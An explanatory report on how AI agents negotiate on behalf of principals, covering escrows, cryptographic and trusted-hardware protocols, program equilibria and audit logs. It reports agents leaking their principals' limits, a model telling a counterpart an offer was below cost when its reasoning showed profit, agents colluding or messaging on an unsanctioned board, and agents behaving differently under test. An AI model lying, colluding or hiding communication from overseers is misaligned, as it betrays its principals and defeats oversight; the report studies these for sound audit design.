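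A mediator program could have helped. Each agent would tell the program how much every option was worth to it and the lowest total it would accept. The program would search all 1,024 packages for one that at least four agents preferred to no deal, then cast the agents' votes for it together. Cryptography might let the program do this without showing anyone the figures. Hard bargainers would still have a reason to exaggerate their minimum, and if enough of them did, the program would find no acceptable package.

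Software can also carry out some package deals all at once. A payment system can transfer two digital assets at the same moment or not at all, so neither side has to concede first. This doesn't work for a cargo of steel, which one side must ship before the other can inspect it. The agent's principal also still has to be able to show what it gained.

Staged steps suit exchanges that can't happen all at once. Suppose one company's agent is buying ten batches of data for $10,000. If the two agents exchange one batch and $1,000 at a time, neither can lose more than one instalment if the other cheats. They can stop automatically when a payment fails to arrive. An agent can also follow Osgood's rules exactly.

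Many steps in software are too easily reversed to show an agent's intentions, since an agent may be able to restore a permission a second after withdrawing it. The agent also needs a lasting identity, or its owner could exploit the trust it has built and start again under another name. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation fell when partners kept changing, which suggests that staged steps will work best between agents that expect to meet repeatedly.

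Speed is another danger. Two agents could complete a year's worth of reciprocal steps in a few seconds, before either owner noticed a problem. Owners should limit how much their agents can give away in a day and require approval for any irreversible step. GPT-5.2's losses in the open-ended crisis games also show the risk of continuing restraint whatever the opponent does. An agent should stop after a fixed number of unanswered steps.

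### Open terms need an arbiter

Ambiguous wording carries over least well to AI agents. Suppose two companies share a cluster of computers, 60% for A and 40% for B, and agree that each will get a "fair share" if some of the machines fail. Both can announce the agreement as a success. But when a tenth of the machines fail, the software that allocates them needs an exact figure for each company. "Fair share" could mean that A keeps its full usual capacity or that both companies are cut by the same proportion, and the software can't do both.

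A language model could choose a reading of "fair share", but that would hide the disagreement without settling it. If each company's agent read the phrase for itself, each might claim machines that the other was using. A single shared model might also give inconsistent readings. When Jensen and colleagues asked models each crisis question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed on just 43% of the questions. The questions were about nuclear strategy, not contracts, but the result is a reason to test a model's consistency before letting it interpret anything important.

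As in a treaty, the parties can keep the vague phrase in public and give the software a definite instruction. If they can't agree on an instruction, they should name an arbiter in advance to interpret the phrase. The contract must also specify which event sends the question to the arbiter, how long the arbiter has to answer, and what the software does in the meantime.

That temporary instruction can favour one side. If A keeps its full 60% until the arbiter rules, A will want to delay the ruling. If both companies take the same proportional cut, A gets 54% of the original capacity and B gets 36%, and neither improves its share by delaying. The arbiter can order compensation later if it decides the fair division was different.

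## Negotiation protocols that reveal only the agreement

A mediator program can search for terms that suit both sides only if the agents tell it their reservation values, and each side may worry about who else will see those figures. Lawyers had a similar problem long before AI agents existed, because a plaintiff who makes a reasonable offer early suggests that the case is weak.

*Settlement Escrows* (Miller and Gertner, 1994) proposed letting the plaintiff and the defendant each send a sealed cash offer to the court's clerk before trial. If the defendant offers more than the plaintiff demands, the court imposes a settlement at the midpoint. Otherwise the clerk says nothing, not even whether the other side made an offer, and the parties can go on bargaining.

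Secrecy is especially useful in a lawsuit because anything that weakens one side's case helps the other. A defendant who learns that the plaintiff's injuries were minor will expect to pay less at trial, and so will offer less to settle. With an escrow, the plaintiff can demand a large sum in open talks and submit a realistic one secretly. The escrow also avoids *reactive devaluation*, the tendency to think less of a concession because an adversary offered it, since the adversary never sees the concession unless the case has settled.

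*Settlement escrows* (Babcock and Landeo, 2004) tested the idea in a bargaining experiment based on this model. When the two sides had different information, adding an escrow significantly raised the settlement rate and brought settlements closer to the true damages. The experiment did not measure how settling affected what others thought of the players.

Suggesting an escrow can make a party look weak, just as volunteering for a mediator program can. Miller and Gertner therefore want courts to provide an escrow in every case. This would not force anyone to settle, since a plaintiff could still demand an absurd sum and a defendant could offer nothing.

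### What the price gives away

Suppose a seller will take 40 or more for something and a buyer will pay up to 60. Both report these limits honestly to a program, which announces the midpoint, 50. The seller knows it reported 40, so the buyer must have reported 60. The buyer can work out the seller's limit in the same way. Keeping the bids secret doesn't prevent this, because the price contains the information.

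The program could instead ask each side only whether it accepts a test price of 50, which the parties fixed beforehand. If both say yes, each learns only that the other accepts 50. But a seller who needs 55 and a buyer who would pay 70 would miss a deal, because the seller would refuse 50. The midpoint rule would have given them a price of 62.50.

### Why the midpoint rule rewards misreporting

Under the midpoint rule, if the seller reports 40, a buyer who would pay 60 can report 50 and bring the price down to 45. Each point the buyer understates lowers the price by half a point, as long as there is still a deal. The seller has the same reason to overstate its limit, and if both go too far, they miss a deal that would have suited them both.

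The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how far each side's offer should be from its true limit. Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and neither side knows the other's. In the best-known solution, a seller with a limit of 40 asks for about 52 and a buyer with a limit of 60 bids about 48, so they don't trade. They reach a deal only if the buyer's limit is at least 25 above the seller's.

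A fixed price gives neither side a reason to refuse a deal within its limit, unless it expects a better price to be tested later. A seller with a limit of 40 gains 10 by accepting 50 and nothing by refusing. The drawback is that the price doesn't depend on how much either side would have been willing to give.

| Rule | Pairs that trade | Share of the possible gains from trade |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, if everyone were honest | 50% | 100% |
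| Midpoint, with both sides misreporting as above | 28% | 84% |
| Fixed price of 50 | 25% | 75% |

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if each side privately knows its own limit, and neither can be sure that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary rule can secure every worthwhile deal without money from outside. In the example, 84% is the most any such rule can achieve. Better cryptography can't prevent this loss, because it comes from what the parties choose to report.

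In theory, a sponsor can remove the incentive to misreport by paying each side a bonus equal to half the gap between their bids. If the seller bids 40 and the buyer bids 60, the price is 50 and each bonus is 10, so the buyer pays a net 40, which is the seller's bid. The buyer's own bid now affects only whether there is a deal, so the buyer may as well be honest. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, tested a settlement bonus in an experiment and found that misreporting persisted even when the bonus was large enough to make honesty the best policy whatever the other side did. A designer should therefore not assume that agents or their owners will be honest just because the rule rewards honesty.

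### What "no deal" reveals

A failed attempt still reveals something, though less than an open refusal. Miller and Gertner point out that a defendant who offers nothing learns nothing from the clerk's silence, because no plaintiff would have matched that offer. But suppose the defendant makes a serious offer, half of all plaintiffs have weak cases, and 80% of those would submit a demand low enough to match, while plaintiffs with strong cases never would. After a failed match, the defendant should lower the estimated chance that the case is weak from 50% to about 17%. That tends to raise the next offer, so some plaintiffs with weak cases will avoid a match in the hope of seeming strong.

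Repeated attempts make the problem much worse. Suppose a seller leaves an honest figure of 40 in the program while the buyer tries 30, then 31, then 32, and so on. The first match comes at 40, and the buyer takes the entire gain. If a match doesn't bind anyone, the buyer can search faster by halving the range each time, which locates a limit between 0 and 100 to within one point in seven attempts.

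Even the prospect of a second attempt does harm, because each side can try an aggressive figure first and save the realistic one for later. Miller and Gertner recommend a single attempt unless the parties will learn something important before the next one. They suggest one soon after the plaintiff files the case, one before the two sides start exchanging evidence, and one just before trial. AI agents could make thousands of attempts in a minute, so a program needs to enforce the limit per owner rather than per agent.

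### What agents give away in conversation

Agents that negotiate by talking can reveal much more than a sealed bid would. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) contains 200 tasks in which three to seven agents have to agree on a proposal within ten rounds, and each agent has private facts that matter to the outcome. In one task, a commissioner negotiating a renewable energy project wants a quick deal because a large data centre is coming, but a confidentiality agreement forbids him to mention the data centre. The agent playing him tells another party about urgent pressures and a new mega project.

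| Model | Private facts leaked without instructions about secrecy | Leaked when told what to keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

(The abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's rate when told to keep secrets, but the results show 25.0%.) Most of these leaks were hints. GPT-5 disclosed only 5% of the facts in full when it had those instructions. But if an agent hints that it is in a hurry, its opponent knows enough to hold out for better terms. A GPT-5 model also judged what counted as a leak. Newer models may do better.

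Negotiators can still reach agreement when information leaks. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who alone knew the level of demand bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational players. Under the main tests' assumption that delay reduces the value of a deal, the extra rounds destroyed 21% to 34% of the possible gains.

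People also settle more slowly when they know different things. In the experiment in *Why Wait to Settle?*, this lengthened the average time to settlement by up to 90% in some conditions. A sealed-bid program would save time by giving an answer after one round, though it would probably miss some of the deals that Liang and Xu's agents eventually reached.

In the supply-chain study, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. Of the variation in who gained more that the study's design could explain, 90% came from how patient each agent was prompted to be. Both agents knew these patience levels. Owners therefore have reason to make their agents seem patient, just as governments have reason to seem resolute.

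### Computing a result without a clerk

The parties to a sealed-bid negotiation have to trust whoever opens the bids. *Secure multiparty computation* removes the need for that person by using cryptography to let the parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs.

The fixed-price test is a simple case. Each agent has a secret answer to the price of 50, yes or no, and the two want to learn only whether both said yes. One standard method has four steps:

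1. The seller's agent prepares four locked boxes, one for each combination of answers. (In software, these are encrypted messages.) The box for two yeses contains "deal" and the others contain "no deal". Each box needs two keys, one for the seller's answer and one for the buyer's.
2. The seller's agent shuffles the boxes and sends them to the buyer's agent, along with the key for the seller's own answer. The key is a random number, so it doesn't show which answer it stands for.
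3. The buyer's agent obtains the key for its own answer by a procedure called *oblivious transfer*. This lets it take one of two keys without seeing the other, and without the seller's agent finding out which it took.
4. The buyer's agent now has two keys, which open exactly one box. It reads the result and reports it.

The cryptography hides everything except what the result implies. If the buyer's agent said yes and the result is "no deal", the agent knows that the seller refused. If it said no, the result is "no deal" whatever the seller answered, so the agent learns nothing.

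The agents compare two numbers, such as a bid and a demand, using a chain of these steps, where the boxes at each step contain the keys for the next.

Votes can be secret too. Suppose three servers count them, and a yes is recorded as 1. An agent voting yes might send 412 to the first server, 87 to the second and 502 to the third. These add up to 1,001, or 1 if everyone ignores the thousands. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all the agents, and the three totals, added the same way, give the number of yes votes. A server that sees only the 412 can't tell whether the agent voted yes or no. To read one agent's vote, all three servers would have to share what they received.

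The work grows quickly with the number of issues, a problem examined in *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Sakuma, Kawachi and Okuhara, 2025). Doubling the five issues in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations to ten would raise the number of possible packages from 1,024 to more than a million. An agent may therefore have to shortlist packages first, although the shortlist can reveal what it wants.

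The basic methods assume that each side follows the steps, though it may try to learn from the messages it receives. A dishonest seller's agent could put "deal" in all four boxes, so that the buyer seemed to accept a price it had refused. Stronger versions make each side prove that it followed the rules, which takes more computation. But no version can check that an agent reported its owner's true limit.

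### Bargaining inside a protected processor

Some negotiations can't easily be reduced to numbers. An inventor has to describe an idea before an investor can value it, but an investor who has heard the idea may no longer need to pay for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow identified this paradox. In 2025 Matthew Stephenson and colleagues proposed a way round it for AI agents. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) describes their proposal.

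Both sides send agents into a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor whose contents outsiders cannot read. Before sending in any secrets, each side checks an *attestation*, a proof from the hardware that the agreed program is running unaltered. The inventor's agent can then describe the whole idea, and the investor's agent can ask questions about it. If they agree, the program releases the agreement as a binding contract. If they don't, it deletes the entire conversation, which human negotiators can't guarantee because they can't deliberately forget what they have heard.

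The program should also control the payment and release it at the same moment as the idea. Otherwise the investor could receive the idea and then refuse to pay. The inventor's agent could also accept a bad deal, as Liang and Xu's weakest models often did. The inventor would then have lost the idea and could not read the conversation to find out why the agent accepted. A minimum price set in the program would limit the damage, because neither agent could negotiate below it.

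### Whether agents act on evidence of security

The scheme works only if the agents disclose information freely when it is safe and withhold it when it isn't. Bottazzi and Park tested this with ten models, each playing an inventor's agent that had to answer an investor's question. They ran each model on ten inventions under four conditions, five times each, for 2,000 runs in all. Another model scored how much each answer disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

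| What the inventor's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not protected | 0.303 |
| It is protected, with no proof | 0.445 |
| It is protected, and the check passed | 0.468 |
| It is protected, but the check failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check than after a bare claim of security, which is encouraging. But a bare claim raised disclosure by almost half, so a dishonest host could get secrets out of many agents just by telling them they were safe. A passed check added little more on average, but the models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 with a bare claim to 0.64 with a passed check. GPT-5.2 barely changed, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed about 71% less when the check passed.

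The checks were simulated, and no agent ran in a protected environment. A more realistic test would be hard to score, because the hardware would hide the answers from the researchers. Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of trust, since a cautious agent might believe the proof and still disclose little.

Bottazzi and Park had found a similar problem when they let models negotiate secret pacts in the board game Diplomacy. They expected more alliances, but the players with protected talks exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer, weaker alliances.

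An owner can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by having ordinary software check the attestation and hand over the secret only if the check passes. The agent then needs only an instruction on how much to disclose. This protects the owner from a fake environment, but the agent may still be too guarded in a real one.

### Choosing between cryptography and hardware

Parties who use multiparty computation rely on published mathematics and on the assumption that not too many participants cheat together. Those who use trusted hardware rely instead on the processor's manufacturer and on a program that may contain mistakes.

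| | Secure multiparty computation | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the parties must trust | Enough of the participants, and whoever wrote the software | The chip maker and whoever wrote the program |
| Cost | Heavy computation and many messages, growing with the number of packages | Close to that of ordinary computing |
| Best use | Prices, votes and rankings | Conversations and documents |
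| Likely failures | A participant quits halfway, or several pool their secrets | A flaw in the chip exposes everything inside it |

Security researchers have found flaws in protected processors, and someone could exploit one without the owner of a secret ever finding out. For negotiating a single price, multiparty computation seems the better choice, because the calculation is small and no single machine ever holds both sides' limits. It is much less practical for a long conversation between language models, which need a lot of computing power even without encryption. Two companies that want their agents to discuss an unpatented design will probably have to choose between trusting the hardware and disclosing less.

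### When the final terms are public

A protocol that hides the bids still reveals the agreement, so how much face a party saves depends on whether its audience objects to the way it yielded or to the terms. Suppose that, in the dispute over a prize worth 100, each side loses 15 by yielding openly: 10 from the way it yields, such as making the first offer or coming down step by step, and 5 from the terms. Hiding the bids removes the 10, so each side needs only 45 instead of 55, and honest reports produce an even split. If the whole 15 comes from the terms, each agent still has to report 55, and the program finds no deal.

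Miller and Gertner expect escrows to help less when a defendant wants a reputation for toughness to deter other lawsuits. Later claimants care about how much the defendant paid, not who named the figure first. Suppose a company expects to lose 60 by fighting a claim and can settle it for 50. If news of the settlement attracts another claim that also settles for 50, the company has spent an extra 50 to save 10. It could keep the amount confidential, but then it would be making a secret concession that might be exposed.

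Outsiders who see only a price of 50 learn that both sides accepted it, whichever price rule produced it. Under the midpoint rule, though, a seller may work out that the buyer would have paid 60, and ask for more next time. Parties who will meet again therefore have a reason to prefer a fixed price, even though it misses some deals. If an independent valuer sets that price, each side can also say that the figure wasn't its opponent's.

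A protocol can't undo a public pledge. If A has told its voters that it will take no less than 60, they will compare the result with 60 however the agents reached it. A party that wants this kind of protection should submit its sealed bid before it names a figure in public.

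## How much of an AI agent's bargaining should be visible

An AI agent can make concessions with less damage to its principal's reputation if outsiders can't see how it bargained. But the principal needs to know whether the agent bargained well, and an auditor may need to know whether it broke any rules. If the principal is a government, voters also have a claim to know what it gave away in their name.

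### Open and closed doors

Stasavage (2004) argues in *Open-door or closed-door?* that negotiators who bargain in public have a reason to take hard positions to prove their loyalty to the people they represent, even when a softer position would serve those people better. His evidence comes from eighteenth-century disputes about publicity in national parliaments and a more recent dispute about opening the deliberations of the EU's Council of Ministers.

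*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* models a similar problem for hired negotiators. Their principals are unsure how well the negotiators can judge what the opponent wants. If the principals watch the whole process, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively than they would in private, to look skilled.

The company that sells an AI agent wants customers, even though the agent itself has no career to protect. Suppose one agent sells a used car for $9,000 after ten tough messages, and another sells an identical car for $9,200 by accepting the first offer. An owner who reads both conversations may well prefer the first agent. If developers train agents on ratings that reflect this preference, the agents may learn to posture.

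The case against private bargaining is that it lets negotiators betray the people they represent. In a model by Malis and Smith (2021), a leader can trade a concession for a visit from a foreign power only if a domestic rival can't observe the talks. AI agents could make similar trades if, for example, a seller's agent offered the buyer's agent a good marketplace rating in return for a higher price. The buyer would see only the price and the agent's good rating.

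Private talks can also hurt people who are not represented in them. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that private consultations at the WTO let governments strike deals that disadvantage other countries. *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, by Agranov and Tergiman, reports an experiment in which people competing for favours from those in power used private channels to make back-room deals. When all communication had to be public, they competed less and the outcomes were more equal.

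But making meetings public may only move the bargaining elsewhere. *Negotiating with your mouth full*, which uses data on the Council of the European Union from 1990 to 2019, argues that as formal meetings become public, negotiators have reason to take sensitive issues to informal settings such as breaks. Similarly, an AI agent's log is of little use if the agent can also bargain through an unrecorded channel.

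### What the final terms leave out

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) shows why an owner needs to see the conversation as well as the deal to judge an agent. Liu had 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download) negotiate refunds, bills, deposits and sales for a simulated principal, against a scripted opponent. The principal set a limit, named facts to keep private, and required the agent to ask before accepting some offers. Software then checked each log for breaches of duties taken from the law on human agents.

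The models reached 13,755 agreements, and 48% of them breached at least one of three duties: to be loyal, to stay within the agent's authority, and to keep information confidential. The rate ranged from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. Models that closed more deals tended to be more faithful overall, but an owner can infer little from that about any particular deal.

Many of the breaches can't be seen in the final terms. Depending on the model, agents told the opponent their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, but accepted terms worse than the limit in only 1% to 26%. In one dispute over a bill, the best model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, asked for a credit of $165 and added that its client would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145. The deal closed at $145. A client who saw only that figure would know that the agent had respected her limit, but not that it had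 told the other side what it was.

Liu's scripted opponent always exploits a limit it learns, which real opponents often fail to do, so the benchmark's results are close to the worst case for disclosing a limit. The benchmark also left out the leading commercial models, which may disclose less.

### When agents know more about each other

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent should learn about its counterpart. In the main experiments, copies of the same model bargained with each other. Under coarse disclosure, agents learned something general, such as how the other side ranked the goods, and under full disclosure they learned its exact values.

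| Market | Model | Share of possible gains, coarse disclosure | Share of possible gains, full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of two goods | GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Exchange of two goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

Nine of the ten models did worse in auctions under full disclosure. Sellers set their asking prices further above their costs, and most models' buyers bid further below what the goods were worth to them. As a result, some buyers and sellers failed to trade even though both could have gained, as also happens under the midpoint rule for sealed bids.

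In bargaining over a single price, disclosure could produce more agreements but less equal ones. When GPT-5.1 agents had four messages, full disclosure raised their agreement rate from 70% to 93%. The average balance score among the agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24, where 1 is an equal split and 0 means one side takes everything.

Exact values were more useful when the negotiation was more complex. With ten kinds of goods to exchange, nine of the ten models did better under full disclosure. It also mattered who received the values. In one set of two-good markets, the four models tested did better with coarse disclosure when they negotiated directly. But when a third copy of the model mediated by proposing a trade, giving it the exact values led to nearly the maximum gains. This supports giving reservation values to a mediator program but not to the opponent.

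An auditor may also want to see more than the messages. In the logs, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost, although its private reasoning had just calculated a profit of 2.6. It later refused 26, and both sides lost a profitable deal. The messages alone would not have shown that the claim was false. Written reasoning isn't fully reliable either, since a Sonnet buyer concluded that it should reject a price and then accepted it.

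These were controlled games with known values, and the results varied so much between models that an owner should test the particular agents involved.

### Programs that can read each other

Letting agents read each other's code goes further than revealing their values, and in theory it can end a deadlock. In the earlier game, a party that yields alone loses face and gets −1, while the other gets 4. Both stand firm and get 0, although each would get 3 if both yielded.

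Now suppose each side submits a program that reads the other's program before moving. Both submit the same one, which yields if the other program is identical and otherwise stands firm. Both yield and get 3. If B submits a different program, A's program stands firm and B gets at most 0, so neither side gains by switching. Tennenholtz named this a *program equilibrium* in 2004, though according to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the same program appeared in print as early as 1984.

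This arrangement is fragile because adding even a comment to one program's code would make the other stand firm (Critch, 2016, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*). Bárász and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use programs whose code doesn't have to match. One of them searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will yield, and yields only if it finds one.

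When two of these programs meet, each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. Under the theorem, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the statement does have a proof. If the statement "both programs yield" had a proof, each program would find it and yield, which would make the statement true. The statement therefore has a proof, and both programs yield if they search for long enough.

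*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the idea to private information. A seller's program might reveal its minimum only to a buyer's program that will reveal its maximum and then split the difference, so neither side has to go first. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, programs of this kind can achieve efficient outcomes without a mediator. In practice, the seller would also need some way to check that the buyer's figure is genuine.

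Language models can already work with programs like these. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) report that the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such code. However, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that experiments with language models in these games have found deception as well as cooperation.

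### The cost of being readable

An opponent that can read an agent's willingness to yield can exploit it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that a lenient program, which yields unless it can prove that its opponent will stand firm, will yield to a strict one, which stands firm unless it can prove that its opponent will yield. The programs are mirror images, so they must make opposite moves, and the strict one never yields to an opponent that stands firm. In the game above, the lenient program gets −1 and the strict one gets 4.

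A seller faces the same danger if the buyer's agent can read the seller's minimum price. The seller can avoid it by showing only a conditional rule, such as a promise to accept the mediator program's price if the buyer does too.

Disclosure is useless if an agent can act differently from what it has shown. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when both sides can change their behaviour undetected, showing each other their programs makes no new outcomes possible. A dishonest owner could show one set of instructions and run another. Trusted hardware can prove which program is running, but nobody can reliably predict what a language model will do by reading its weights and instructions. Testing the agent beforehand helps only if it can't tell a test from a real negotiation. Many companies will also be unwilling to reveal their agents' code, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025)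 warns that requiring them to do so may be impractical.

Cooperation between agents is also harmful when they are supposed to compete or check each other. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation stood for collusion, programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents being tested in July had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. An agent that audits negotiations should therefore have no private channel to the agents it audits, and preferably should not run on the same model as they do.

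### Four readers and four kinds of access

The simplest form of access is a full log of the messages, offers and written reasoning. A *sealed log* is the same record, encrypted so that it can be opened only for a stated cause, such as a complaint, a court order or a random audit. The program should publish a short digital fingerprint of the log when the parties sign, so anyone who opens it later can check that nobody has altered it. Two or more people can each hold part of the key, so none of them can open the log alone.

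*Delayed publication* releases the record on a date fixed in advance. The last option is to prove that the agent followed a rule. The owner locks the agent's limit in an encrypted record before the talks. Afterwards, a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can confirm that the price was within the limit.

| Reader | Full log | Sealed log | Delayed publication | Proof that a rule was followed |
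|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpart | Shows how much further the agent would have gone | Useful if it alleges fraud | Still informs the next negotiation | Best choice: shows that the agent had authority to sign |
| Principal | Best choice, once the talks are over | Enough for small, routine deals | Too late to challenge a bad deal | Misses leaks and poor bargaining |
| Auditor | More than it needs for routine deals | Best choice | Too late to stop a faulty agent | Good for screening many deals |
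| Public | Encourages posturing and exposes private limits | Useful through an auditor's report | Best choice for public bodies | Best choice for private deals that affect others |

The principal should see its own agent's log, but not the opponent's private reasoning. It should judge the agent mainly by comparing terms across many deals, because an agent rewarded for tough talk will posture.

An auditor can detect frequent breaches by opening only a few logs. If an agent breaches a duty in 18% of its deals, as Liu's best model did, an auditor who opens the logs of ten deals at random has an 86% chance of finding at least one breach. If the agent made 1,000 deals that year, each deal has only a 1% chance of being opened, and the auditor can keep its contents confidential. The added risk of exposure is far below the one in six that ruined the secret concession in the earlier example.

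Proofs are easy to check but narrow in what they show. The $145 deal would pass a test that checked only whether the agent had respected its limit. Liu also tried a software guard on one model's binding decisions. It removed nearly all unauthorised agreements but did nothing to stop the agent disclosing secrets. Preventing that requires someone or something to read the messages.

A public body should publish its logs after both sides have carried out their concessions, but early enough for voters to judge the officials responsible, which Americans could not do in the November 1962 elections. A company that buys steel every year has more reason to keep its logs sealed, because a supplier could infer a lot about this year's limit from last year's.

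### What the law requires

Current law requires some of these records, but mostly for reasons unrelated to bargaining. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and their providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties have not yet taken effect. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes some systems that apply the law to the facts in alternative dispute resolution, which could cover a mediator program, but haggling over a refund is not in itself a high-risk use. The general logging rule doesn't require a record of every message or of the agent's reasons.

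Other rules depend on who the principal is. American brokers must keep communications about their business for at least three years, presumably including messages an agent sends for them. European data protection law, however, forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

Deleting records of failed negotiations, as in the scheme for selling inventions inside a protected processor, also carries a legal risk. American federal courts can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence once it should expect litigation. Keeping a sealed log is safer in such cases, although a court may order the parties to open it.
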